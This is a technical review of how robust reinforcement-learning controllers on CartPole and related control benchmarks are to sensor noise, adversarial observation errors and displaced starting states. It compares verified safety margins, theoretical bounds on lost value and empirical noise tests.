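# Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning Controllers to State Perturbations, and What Verified Safety Margins Say About It

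## Learned controllers, perturbations and margins

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a function that takes the measured state of the system and returns an action. Today this function is usually a neural network. Measurements contain errors, and outside forces disturb real systems. A network that performs perfectly on error-free readings can choose a bad action when a reading differs only slightly, and ordinary training does not rule this out.

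Researchers study this weakness in two ways. Some test the controller by adding noise, searching for harmful errors or pushing the system, and record when the controller fails. Others prove that no error below a certain size, called a verified margin, can cause a failure. The central question is whether the verified margin predicts the test results, and stating it exactly requires some definitions.

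### CartPole as a decision process

CartPole is a simulated cart on a frictionless track with a pole hinged to it. In the standard version, documented in Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the policy receives four numbers at each step (cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. All four variables start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends in failure if the pole leans more than 12° (0.2095 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre; otherwise it ends after 500 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1.

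OCaml's *package fehu*, a port of the simulator, lists the physical constants. A step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a full episode takes ten seconds. Reading the constants in SI units, each push applies 10 newtons to a 1 kg cart carrying a 0.1 kg pole. By the usual equations of motion, one push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second. A controller stuck on one action fails in about nine steps, but a competent controller can normally correct a single wrong push near the upright position.

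The general form of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) writes it as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma\rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma \leq 1$ is a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The return of an episode is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

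With $\gamma = 1$, the return on CartPole is the number of steps survived. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a full episode has a return of 99.3, and an episode in which the pole falls at step 250 still has a return of 91.9, so a high discounted return is weak evidence that the pole stayed up. The Farama Foundation also documents an optional reward of 0 per step and −1 at failure, under which the undiscounted return depends only on whether the controller failed.

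Many CartPole policies come from Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action and takes the action with the higher estimate. Such a policy divides the four-dimensional state space into a region where it pushes left and a region where it pushes right. A measurement error changes the action only if it moves the measured state across the boundary between these regions. A balancing controller spends much of its time near that boundary because it has to alternate pushes to hold the pole still. A tiny error there can flip the action without doing much harm.

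### Four disturbances under one name

The literature uses "state perturbation" for four different things. One is sensor noise, a random error in the reading. The controller receives $s_t + \delta_t$ instead of the true state $s_t$, with $\delta_t$ drawn from some distribution. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that sorts disturbances by where they enter the control loop, offers Gaussian and bounded uniform noise as defaults.

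An adversarially chosen observation error has the same form, except that an opponent picks $\delta_t$ to do the most damage within a size limit. The opponent may be a real attacker or just a way to reason about the worst possible sensor error. Venkatesh and colleagues give their attacker the true state and, in the strongest attacks, the controller's own value estimates, while the controller receives only the false reading. The error does not change the physics, so it causes harm only through the controller's wrong actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setting as a "state-adversarial" decision process and illustrates it with a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and hits a wall.

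Chosen errors do far more harm in practice than random errors of the same maximum size. Suppose that harm requires all four CartPole readings to err in one particular direction, each by at least nine tenths of the limit. An adversary can cause this at every step. Uniform noise causes it at a given step with probability $0.05^4$, about six in a million, and it would probably have to happen over several steps before the pole fell.

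A push or an unusual starting position changes the true state, which the controller reads correctly and has to recover from. When the dynamics change, for example because the pole is heavier or longer than in training, the readings are still correct but familiar actions have unfamiliar consequences. Gu and colleagues put such internal shifts in a separate category, and give the example of a simulated robot whose torso grows from 0.3 to 0.5. Published tests sometimes combine displacements with changed dynamics. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, varied the cart's starting position and rotation together with the mass and length of the pole, and found 38 failures in 1,000 samples. That count doesn't show how many failures a displaced start alone would have caused. The subject here is noise, adversarial observation errors and physical displacements, and changed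 dynamics are included only for contrast.

Feedback makes all of these perturbations harder to analyse than errors in a task such as image classification. An observation error that changes one action also changes the true state at the next step, and therefore every later reading. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes perturbations that cascade through a trajectory and compound over time.

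### The perturbation ball and its units

To speak of a "largest tolerable error" one needs a measure of size. The usual choice is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest error in any single variable. The set of readings allowed at true state $s$ is then

$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\tilde{s} : |\tilde{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every variable } i\}.$$

Mathematicians call this set a ball, although its shape is a box. Every variable can be wrong by the full $\varepsilon$ at the same time, and in a sustained attack this can happen at every step. Zhang and colleagues call $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget. When the starting state is displaced instead, the same box surrounds the intended starting state, and the displacement happens only once.

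A single number $\varepsilon$ applied to metres, radians and radians per second can be interpreted only if we know how the variables were scaled. Venkatesh and colleagues allow 0.05 in raw CartPole coordinates, although their network receives inputs rescaled to between −1 and 1. In raw units, 0.05 is 2% of the distance from the centre to the cart's position limit and 24% of the pole angle that ends an episode. It is also the largest value any variable takes at the start of an episode. Their standard agent scored 500 on clean readings and averaged 291 under uniform random noise of this size, with a standard deviation of 181 across five training runs.

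In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish and colleagues scale each variable by its possible range. Their CartPole ranges are ±2.4 for position, ±0.419 radians for angle and ±5 for both velocities. Zhang and colleagues apply the budget to the normalised states of simulated robots, and to pixel values between 0 and 1 in video games, where a budget of 1/255 is one step of brightness. Normalising usually means subtracting a variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The table converts $\varepsilon = 0.05$ into physical errors on CartPole. Its second row uses the full width of the interval as the "range", and its last row uses standard deviations invented for illustration (0.5 m, 0.3 m/s, 0.02 rad and 0.3 rad/s).

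| Scaling | Position | Velocity | Pole angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.05 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 rad (2.9°) | 0.05 rad/s |
| By range | 0.24 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.042 rad (2.4°) | 0.5 rad/s |
| Normalised | 0.025 m | 0.015 m/s | 0.001 rad (0.06°) | 0.015 rad/s |

The angle error in the last row is a fiftieth of the raw one. Normalising can also make budgets harder to compare between controllers. A steadier controller produces smaller standard deviations, so the same normalised $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a smaller physical error. If two controllers are each normalised with their own statistics, the difference between their budgets partly reflects the difference between those statistics.

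Krish and colleagues found a failing CartPole trajectory at 1.6% noise but made a mistake converting that noise level to radians. They list the angle error as 0.1338 radians, more than half the lean that ends an episode, whereas their stated range gives 0.0134 radians, under one degree.

Gaussian noise has no maximum, so no ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$ contains all of it. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) suggests setting $\varepsilon$ to two standard deviations of the sensor error, which covers about 95% of readings. That is reasonable for one decision based on one sensor reading, but a full CartPole episode has 2,000 independent readings, and about 90 of them would have errors larger than $\varepsilon$. To have a 95% chance that no error in the episode exceeds $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ must be about 4.2 standard deviations.

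### Three margins and their order

We define three quantities for a fixed property (for example, that the pole stays within 12° and the cart within 2.4 units), set of starting states and horizon of $T$ steps. The true margin $m$ is the largest budget at which no allowed perturbation, from any of those starts, makes the controller violate the property within the horizon. It depends on the controller and the system, and is usually unknown. The verified margin $v$ is the largest budget for which some method has proved the property. The measured failure threshold $u$ is the smallest budget at which a test has produced a violation.

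The three always stand in the same order:

$$v \le m \le u.$$

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. If a sound method has proved the property at budget $v$, no perturbation within that budget causes a violation, so $m$ is at least $v$. If a test at budget $u$ has found a sequence of errors that makes the pole fall, the same sequence is available at every larger budget because the boxes are nested, so $m$ cannot exceed $u$. More computing time for the proof can raise $v$ and more searching for failures can lower $u$, but the true margin stays between them. Krish and colleagues explore possible trajectories in increasing order of the noise they require. If their search is stopped early, the noise level reached so far is a certified lower bound on the margin for the chosen start and horizon.

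The derivation assumes that the proof and the test address the same problem, but in published comparisons they often don't. The perturbation sets must match in norm, in units and in which variables may err. The horizons must also match, because a longer run gives the controller more chances to fail, so the true margin can shrink but not grow as $T$ increases. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019), many cart-pole networks earned perfect reward over the training horizon but became unstable in longer simulations without any perturbation. Their long-run margin is therefore zero, even if a proof establishes a positive margin over a short horizon. Krish and colleagues cap their CartPole trajectories at 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, so a failure below their threshold in a 500-step test would not contradict their result.

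The verified property must also match the one tested. Single-decision verification covers the controller's output for all inputs near one state, without modeling what happens next, whereas closed-loop verification covers whole trajectories of the controller and system. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every time step and still violate safety as errors build up over a long run. Many tests also report a drop in average return, which is different from a first failure. A closed-loop proof holds only for the equations it uses. If the real cart has friction and the model has none, the ordering holds for the model but may not hold for the cart.

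The margins used in classical control theory measure a different kind of robustness from $\varepsilon$ and cannot be converted into it. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the gain margin of a linear feedback loop as the range of factors by which its gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin as the phase shift it tolerates, such as one caused by a time delay. One of the paper's example loops stays stable until the gain grows 3.6-fold or the phase shifts by 29.1°. These are lasting changes to the whole loop, while $\varepsilon$ limits an additive error in each reading. A bounded sensor error of any size cannot destabilize a stable linear loop and only makes the system wander in proportion to the error, so an error budget is meaningful there only once someone adds limits like CartPole's 12°. Learned controllers can have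 classical margins as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compares a classical controller with four learned ones on measures that include the gain margin and the delay margin (the extra time delay a loop tolerates), and *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) adds a training step that enforces margins against simultaneous changes of gain and phase.

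### What it means for a margin to predict

"The verified margin predicts robustness" can mean that the bound is valid, meaning that no matching test produces a failure below $v$. Soundness guarantees this, so a counterexample would indicate a bug or a broken assumption. A valid margin can still be uninformative, since a margin of zero is always valid.

It can also mean that the bound is tight, with $v/m$ close to 1. Because $m$ is unknown, researchers use $v/u$ instead, which is never larger than $v/m$, so a high value shows that the bound is tight. A low value may reflect a weak proof or a weak test, and researchers cannot tell which from the ratio alone.

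It can also mean that the bound ranks controllers correctly, so that the one with the larger verified margin is more robust. A valid bound does not guarantee this. Suppose controller A has a verified margin of 0.01 and a true margin of 0.06, while controller B has a verified margin of 0.02 and a true margin of 0.03. Both bounds are valid, but they rank B above A even though A is more robust. Tighter bounds make such errors less likely. If every verified margin is at least a fraction $\rho$ of the true one, then A is certainly more robust than B whenever $v_A > v_B/\rho$, where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the verified margins. With $\rho = 0.5$, a verified margin more than twice as large is enough, and with $\rho = 0.1$ it has to be more than ten times as large. A very loose method can still rank controllers perfectly if it always recovers the same fraction of the true margin, such as a tenth. Measured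 thresholds can also misrank controllers if the search for failures works better on one than on another.

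## What theory says about the loss a perturbation can cause

The state-adversarial decision process of Zhang and colleagues adds an adversary to an ordinary Markov decision process. At the true state $s$, the adversary $\nu$ chooses a false reading $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, such as the box $B_\varepsilon(s)$. The controller picks its action from the false reading, with probabilities $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the system moves on from the true state. Working out how much a given controller can lose in this setting is fairly easy in principle, but finding the controller that does best under attack is much harder.

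### The strongest adversary against a given controller

The value of a state is the expected return of an episode that starts there. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the value when the adversary makes it as low as the allowed set permits. It obeys a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr].$$

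Here $\hat s$ is the false reading that the adversary sends.

An algorithm can solve the equation by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the result. This works because each pass is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses $U$ and $W$ to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. For one fixed false reading, the rewards cancel when we subtract the two right-hand sides, leaving $\gamma$ times a weighted average of $U(s') - W(s')$. Taking the minimum over readings cannot increase the largest difference, because the minima of two functions differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 passes reduce the initial error to at most 1% of its size.

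Finding the strongest adversary is a reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's actions are the readings it can send, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The fixed controller becomes part of the environment, so sending $\hat s$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) P(s' \mid s,a)$. Zhang and colleagues prove the equivalence by penalizing readings outside $B(s)$ so heavily that the best adversary never sends them. Standard theorems then show that against a memoryless controller, one whose action depends only on the present reading, the strongest adversary needs neither memory nor randomness.

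The same equation would give the true margin if anyone could solve it exactly. In CartPole with the optional reward of −1 at failure and 0 otherwise, the worst-case value of a starting state is zero exactly when no allowed sequence of errors can ever bring the pole down from that state. The true margin for a run of unlimited length is the largest $\varepsilon$ at which every starting state has a worst-case value of zero.

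McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the time needed to compute an optimal attack grows only polynomially with the size of the decision process. Their result also covers attacks on the true state, the action and the reward. However, the size includes the number of states, and cutting each of CartPole's four variables into 100 intervals already produces 100 million cells, which only approximate the continuous system. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network as the adversary, which is a strong test but doesn't prove that no worse adversary exists.

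### Why there may be no best memoryless controller

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic memoryless policy is best from every state at once. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that this fails under attack. In each state the controller can stay or move on to the next state, in the cycle $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to S_1$. It earns 1 for moving out of $S_1$, for staying in $S_2$ and for staying in $S_3$, and 0 otherwise. The adversary may report any state as any other, and $\gamma = 0.99$. (The paper's printed transitions for $S_2$ and $S_3$ contradict its rewards and values, which fit this stay-or-move version.)

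| Policy | Value without attack ($S_1$, $S_2$, $S_3$) | Value under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 |

The policy that is perfect without attack earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always report a state in which the other action would be right. The remaining policies ignore the reported state, so false reports cannot hurt them. The last row, which is not in the paper but follows from the same equations, shows that choosing actions with a biased coin earns more than choosing with a fair one in every state.

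No memoryless policy, in the table or outside it, is best from every starting state. "Always stay" earns 100 from $S_2$, so a policy that is best from every state must also earn 100 there. That requires staying with certainty whatever the adversary reports, but a policy that does this also stays in $S_1$ forever and earns 0 from there, while a coin flip earns 50. The difficulty comes from requiring one policy to be best from every starting state, so one can still compare policies by their value from a fixed start.

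Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such conflicts are rare in practice. They assume that no allowed error changes which action is optimal. The ordinary optimal policy then chooses an optimal action under every allowed reading, so it loses nothing under attack, and robustness does not reduce natural return. They prove that exceptions to this assumption can occur only within about $\varepsilon$ of states where several actions tie for best or where the value function jumps. They estimate the volume of these exceptions at about $\varepsilon^d$ for $d$ state variables. Their follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), defines the adversary so that the assumption holds and extends the result to methods that train a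 policy directly.

The volume estimate looks too optimistic for CartPole. Near the upright position both pushes are optimal, because the controller can still recover after either one. The choice matters at the edge of the region from which recovery is possible, and there a small error can make it impossible to tell which push is needed. The states near this edge form a thin shell whose volume shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, much more slowly than $\varepsilon^4$. Volume also matters less than whether an adversary who influences many actions in a row can steer the pole into the shell.

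### What memory can recover

In the three-state example, a controller with memory that knows it starts in $S_1$ can move once, then stay forever, and earn the full 100 whatever the adversary reports. No memoryless policy can do this, since the adversary can send the same reading at every step.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give the general reason why memory can help a controller. Once the adversary is fixed, the controller's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each true state produces readings with known probabilities and the controller never sees the state itself. Memory helps when several true states can produce the same reading, since earlier readings and actions can reveal which one is real. It doesn't help if the adversary always adds the same 0.05 radians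 to the pole angle, because a controller trained against that adversary can simply subtract the offset.

A defence against one fixed adversary may fail against a real opponent, who can adapt to the new controller. The full problem is therefore a game in which the controller commits to a policy first and the adversary then responds. McMahan and colleagues prove that the best defence in this game generally depends on history, and that under observation attacks even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. But the best defence is computable in polynomial time if the attacker can change only actions, rewards or true states, and the controller reads the state correctly. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) presents the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria of the game when the policies may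 use history.

A verified margin describes an existing controller, so these hardness results don't rule out computing it. They do mean that a small margin is weak evidence that the task itself is hard to do robustly, because a controller with memory might do far better with the same sensors.

### Two sources of fragility

A controller can fail under small errors because its network computes the wrong function, or because the policy is fragile even when computed perfectly. Zhang and colleagues (2021) isolate the second cause in a gridworld, where an agent moves from cell to cell and earns 1 at the target and −1 at each trap. They compute the optimal policy exactly and store it as a table, so neural network error cannot explain a failure. An adversary that shifts the agent's reported position by one cell up, down, left or right can send the agent into a trap repeatedly and keep it from ever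 reaching the target. They report the resulting return as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted sum, since at the stated $\gamma = 0.9$ a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to only −10.

The researchers then held this adversary fixed and used a solver for partially observable problems to compute a new controller. This controller had only eight internal memory states and earned close to the full reward despite the attack. They did not report how it would perform against an adversary optimised for it.

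McMahan and colleagues give an example in which the loss an attacker can cause depends on the agent's route. The agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with lava cells that each carry a 20-point penalty, and the attacker can act only in two corner regions. The ordinary optimal policy earns 3 points without attack and −100 when the attacker falsifies the agent's position. Another policy takes a path between the two regions and earns 3 points with or without the attacker. Because the policies have the same natural return, a test without perturbations could not distinguish them.

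Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a learned value function can be extremely close to the optimal one on average, and give the right action almost everywhere, while nearly every state has a harmful reading within $\varepsilon$. As an invented example, suppose a single state variable lies between 0 and 1, the budget is 0.01, and the network outputs the wrong action in 50 evenly spaced slivers, each a millionth wide. The slivers cover only 0.005% of the states, so they hardly affect ordinary performance, and uniform noise lands in one about once in 20,000 readings. But they are 0.02 apart, so an adversary can move the reading into one from every state. Li and colleagues conclude that training has to control the largest error in the value function, whereas ordinary training controls something closer to the average error.

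More accurate training can remove the slivers but cannot fix the gridworld policy, because its table was already exact for the task without an adversary. To fix that policy, the designer has to change the objective, by choosing a safer route or adding memory.

### A bound on the lost value

Solving the worst-case Bellman equation is impractical for most controllers, so a simple upper limit on the loss would be useful. Zhang and colleagues (2020) derive one from how much a false reading can change the action probabilities. They measure the change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. With two actions, it is just the change in the probability of pushing left. Let $D$ be the largest such distance between any state and any reading allowed there, and let $V(s)$ be the value without attack. Then for every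 state

$$V(s) - \tilde V(s) \le \alpha D, \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|.$$

The proof treats the attacked controller as an ordinary policy that chooses different actions, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the "worst-case policy". A known inequality then limits how far this policy's value can differ from the original policy's. The 1 in the brackets accounts for reward lost by taking different actions in the same states, and the fraction accounts for the different states those actions lead to. Zhang and colleagues also use the bound to motivate a training penalty on $D$.

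With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, as on CartPole, $\alpha = 2 \times (1 + 9{,}900) = 19{,}802$. No state has a value above 100, so no controller can lose more than 100. The bound is below this limit only if $D$ is below about 0.005, which means that no allowed error can change the probability of pushing left by more than half a percentage point. The threshold for $D$ is roughly $(1-\gamma)/2$, so it gets stricter as the task gets longer.

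Much of this looseness comes from the proof. A more elementary argument compares the attacked and unattacked runs step by step. At each step the two can choose the same action with probability at least $1-D$, and as long as they have always agreed, they are in the same state and have earned the same rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, adding up the possible differences gives

$$V(s) - \tilde V(s) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-D}{1-\gamma(1-D)}.$$

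| Largest distance $D$ | Bound of Zhang and colleagues | Step-by-step bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 99.0 | 33.4 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 19,802 | 100 |

Both bounds are valid, but at $D = 0.01$ only the step-by-step bound is informative. In the three-state example, the policy that moves in $S_1$ and stays elsewhere has $D = 1$ and loses 100. The published bound is 198 times this loss.

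No formula that uses only $D$, $\gamma$ and the range of rewards can improve on the step-by-step bound, because some systems reach it exactly, such as one in which a single wrong action ends all future reward. A CartPole controller can often recover from a single wrong push, but $D$ does not measure recovery, so a tighter bound has to include the system's dynamics.

The bound is even less useful for controllers trained by Q-learning, which choose left or right deterministically. An error of any size can flip the choice if the state is close enough to the boundary between the two actions. $D$ is therefore 1 for every positive budget, and the published bound is 19,802 for both steady and fragile controllers, so it can't be used to rank them.

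A controller can also lose little under attack and still perform badly. One that always pushes left has $D = 0$ and loses nothing to false readings, but its pole falls within about nine steps. Any ranking by loss must therefore take the natural return into account.

### From the network's weights to the bound

To use the bound, one has to find $D$ for a neural network. A common route is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Lr$. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, combine it with the value bound to get

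$$V(s) - \tilde V(s) \le \alpha\, c\, L\, \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ converts a change in the network's output into a change in action probabilities. If the controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every component of its action, $c = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. For a policy that turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, they give $c = 1/4$. With two actions this is correct if $L$ limits the change in the difference between the two outputs. If $L$ limits the Euclidean length of the change in both outputs together, as their own estimate does, the constant should be $\sqrt2/4$, or about 0.35. The norm of the budget matters as well. In a four-variable box of half-width $\varepsilon$, the corners lie $2\varepsilon$ from the centre in Euclidean distance, so a Euclidean $L$ needs that larger distance.

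A CartPole calculation shows how strict the combined bound is. Suppose only the pole angle can be wrong, by up to 0.05 radians, and the controller applies softmax to two outputs. To keep $D$ below 0.005, the difference between those outputs can change by at most 0.4 per radian of pole angle. If such a controller pushes right with probability 50% when the pole is upright, it does so with probability at most 52.1% when the pole leans 12°, the angle at which the episode ends. At this budget, the published bound is therefore informative only for controllers that react too little to balance the pole.

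Any overestimate of $L$ makes this worse. The simplest estimate multiplies the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. This gives a valid upper bound because each layer stretches a change by at most its norm, and common activation functions such as ReLU never stretch it further. But the bound is too large unless the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two signals by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each norm is 10 and the product is 100, but together the layers leave both signals unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product also doesn't account for ReLU units outputting zero over part of their input range, where they pass on no change. And it has to hold for every possible input, including states the system never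 visits.

Pedley and colleagues replace the exact norm of each layer with the smaller of two cruder estimates. One is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The other is the square root of the product of the largest column sum and the largest row sum, both taken over absolute values. For a 64-by-64 matrix with entries of ±1/8 and perpendicular rows, the true norm is 1 and both estimates are 8, so two such layers add a factor of 64. Pruning the network, which sets some of its weights to zero, never increases either estimate, and Pedley and colleagues use this to prove that pruning cannot worsen the certified bound.

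The abstract goes further and claims that pruning never makes the policy less robust, which does not follow. A controller with two continuous actions and the weight matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ is a counterexample. Its true norm is 1.41 and the estimate is 2. Setting the −1 to zero lowers the estimate to 1.73 but raises the true norm to 1.62. The pruned controller is therefore more robust according to the certified bound, although its actions have become more sensitive to errors in the worst direction. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose in practice, and offer a sharper version that depends on the states the controller visits but lacks the guarantee about pruning.

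## Tests with random noise and displaced states on classic control benchmarks

Theoretical bounds are mostly too loose to rank controllers, so most evidence about robustness comes from running the controllers. The simplest tests add random errors to the controller's readings, or start the system in an unusual state, and record what happens. The results depend on the task, the measure and the distribution from which the tester draws the errors or starting states.

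### The benchmarks and what failure means in each

CartPole belongs to a small family of simulated control tasks, most of which come from the same Gymnasium library.

| Benchmark | Task | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Swing a hanging rod up with a weak motor and hold it upright | No built-in failure; every episode runs for 200 steps |
| MountainCar | Rock an underpowered car back and forth until it climbs out of a valley | The car misses the goal within the time limit |
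| Acrobot | Swing a two-link arm, driven only at the middle joint, until its tip passes a set height | The tip stays too low for 500 steps |
| LunarLander | Set a spacecraft down gently on a pad | The craft crashes or flies out of view |
| InvertedPendulum | Balance a pole on a cart with a continuously variable force | The pole leans more than 0.2 radians within 1,000 steps |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Raise a hanging pole on a cart and balance it | The cart leaves the track, or the pole never stays up |

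Pendulum needs the most care because it has no failure event. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) gives its reward per step as $-\theta^2 - 0.1\omega^2 - 0.001a^2$, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $a$ the torque. In the paper's equations, gravity accelerates the rod by $15\sin\theta$ and full torque by only 6, so once the rod leans more than about 24°, the motor can no longer lift it directly and the controller has to build up a swing. A good controller scores about −150, mostly from penalties it cannot avoid while swinging up, and a rod that hangs motionless scores about −1,974. Measuring a failure rate on Pendulum therefore requires choosing a threshold between these two scores.

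In MountainCar and Acrobot, a displaced start usually only delays the controller in reaching the goal, so a drop in return is less serious there than the same percentage drop on InvertedPendulum.

### Five measures and what they hide

The most common test plots average return against noise level. *DR-SAC* (2025) adds zero-mean noise at every step of a cart-pole task and repeats the test at larger standard deviations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses a standard deviation of 0.05 on LunarLander and 0.2 on CartPole. If the CartPole figure is in raw units, about 30% of the angle readings are off by more than 12°, the tilt that ends an episode, so the test is weak evidence of how a controller handles small sensor errors.

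The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises cart-pole experiments from 2022 in which noise in the readings or the dynamics harmed performance much more than noise in the actions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar order in published tests on a simulated running robot. Action noise harmed performance less than observation noise at both tested levels, but its effect grew faster between them, so the order might reverse at a higher level.

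Another problem with CartPole's return is that it is capped at 500, so a controller that barely survives ten seconds gets the same score as one that would balance for an hour. Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. An average of 250 can mean that every pole fell halfway through, or that half the episodes reached 500 and the other half failed almost at once.

Differences between training runs are often larger than differences between methods. Venkatesh and colleagues, for example, found a standard deviation of 181 across five runs. With three runs and that spread, a 95% confidence interval is about ±450, nearly the whole scale. If the tester pools 20 episodes from each run and treats them as 60 independent results with the same spread, the interval shrinks to ±46. This narrow interval describes those three controllers but gives little information about what the training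 method would produce next time.

A failure rate avoids the cap. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) counts how many of 100 episodes avoid violating a constraint under uniform action noise on Pendulum and on a hopping robot. But a failure rate can overstate a learned policy's robustness when another component prevents the failures. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), every disturbed episode on Pendulum and CartPole ended safely because a separate safety filter overrode the learned policy, and the filter intervened more often as the disturbances grew. For swing-up tasks, the tester must also define success. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) requires the pole to be within 15° of vertical, among other conditions, and records how often and how quickly the controller succeeds.

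The remaining measures look for extremes. A tester can search for the starting state with the lowest return, but gets only the worst state that the search happened to find. An empirical region of attraction comes from simulating a grid of starting states and marking those from which the system converges. It leaves the space between grid points untested, as well as anything that happens after the simulation ends. The smallest failing noise is the level at which the first failure appears as the tester turns the noise up. It is a measured failure threshold in the sense defined earlier, and it tends to fall as the number of trials grows. Two laboratories can therefore report different thresholds for the same controller. (Some methods search for this minimum systematically and prove that nothing smaller fails.)

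### Bad trajectories behind good averages

Cyranka and colleagues show that average return can leave out a lot about how a controller behaves. They trained one deep network on Pendulum and another on cart-pole swing-up, then copied each into a network with a single small hidden layer and into short algebraic formulas, which they fitted to the deep network's behaviour and tuned for return. They also tested a Pendulum formula from earlier work. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the starting states with the worst outcomes, sometimes after changing the simulator's time step or integration rule.

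The table gives average returns over 100 episodes, with standard deviations, and the worst return the search found in a run of 1,000 steps. Explicit Euler is a cruder integration rule that adds energy to swinging systems.

| Pendulum controller | Training simulator | Explicit Euler, same step | Worst run, training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula from earlier work | −150 ± 87 | −703 ± 445 | −874 |
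| Network with 10 neurons | −157 ± 99 | −304 ± 308 | −927 |
| Deep network | −149 ± 86 | −138 ± 77 | −426 |

The three controllers have indistinguishable average returns in the training simulator, although their worst runs differ by a factor of two. Changing the integration rule makes their averages clearly different. Halving the time step lowers the formula's average from −150 to −318, but most of this drop comes from the episode having twice as many steps, since the deep network's score also doubles, to −298.

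Rounding errors might produce a bad trajectory in simulation, so Cyranka and colleagues proved that many of the bad trajectories they found exist. They used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval certain to contain the true value. For a trajectory of fixed length, they started from a very narrow interval and propagated it through the simulator. The intervals widen at every step, and one 1,000-step trajectory needed 163 binary digits of precision, compared with 53 in ordinary computation.

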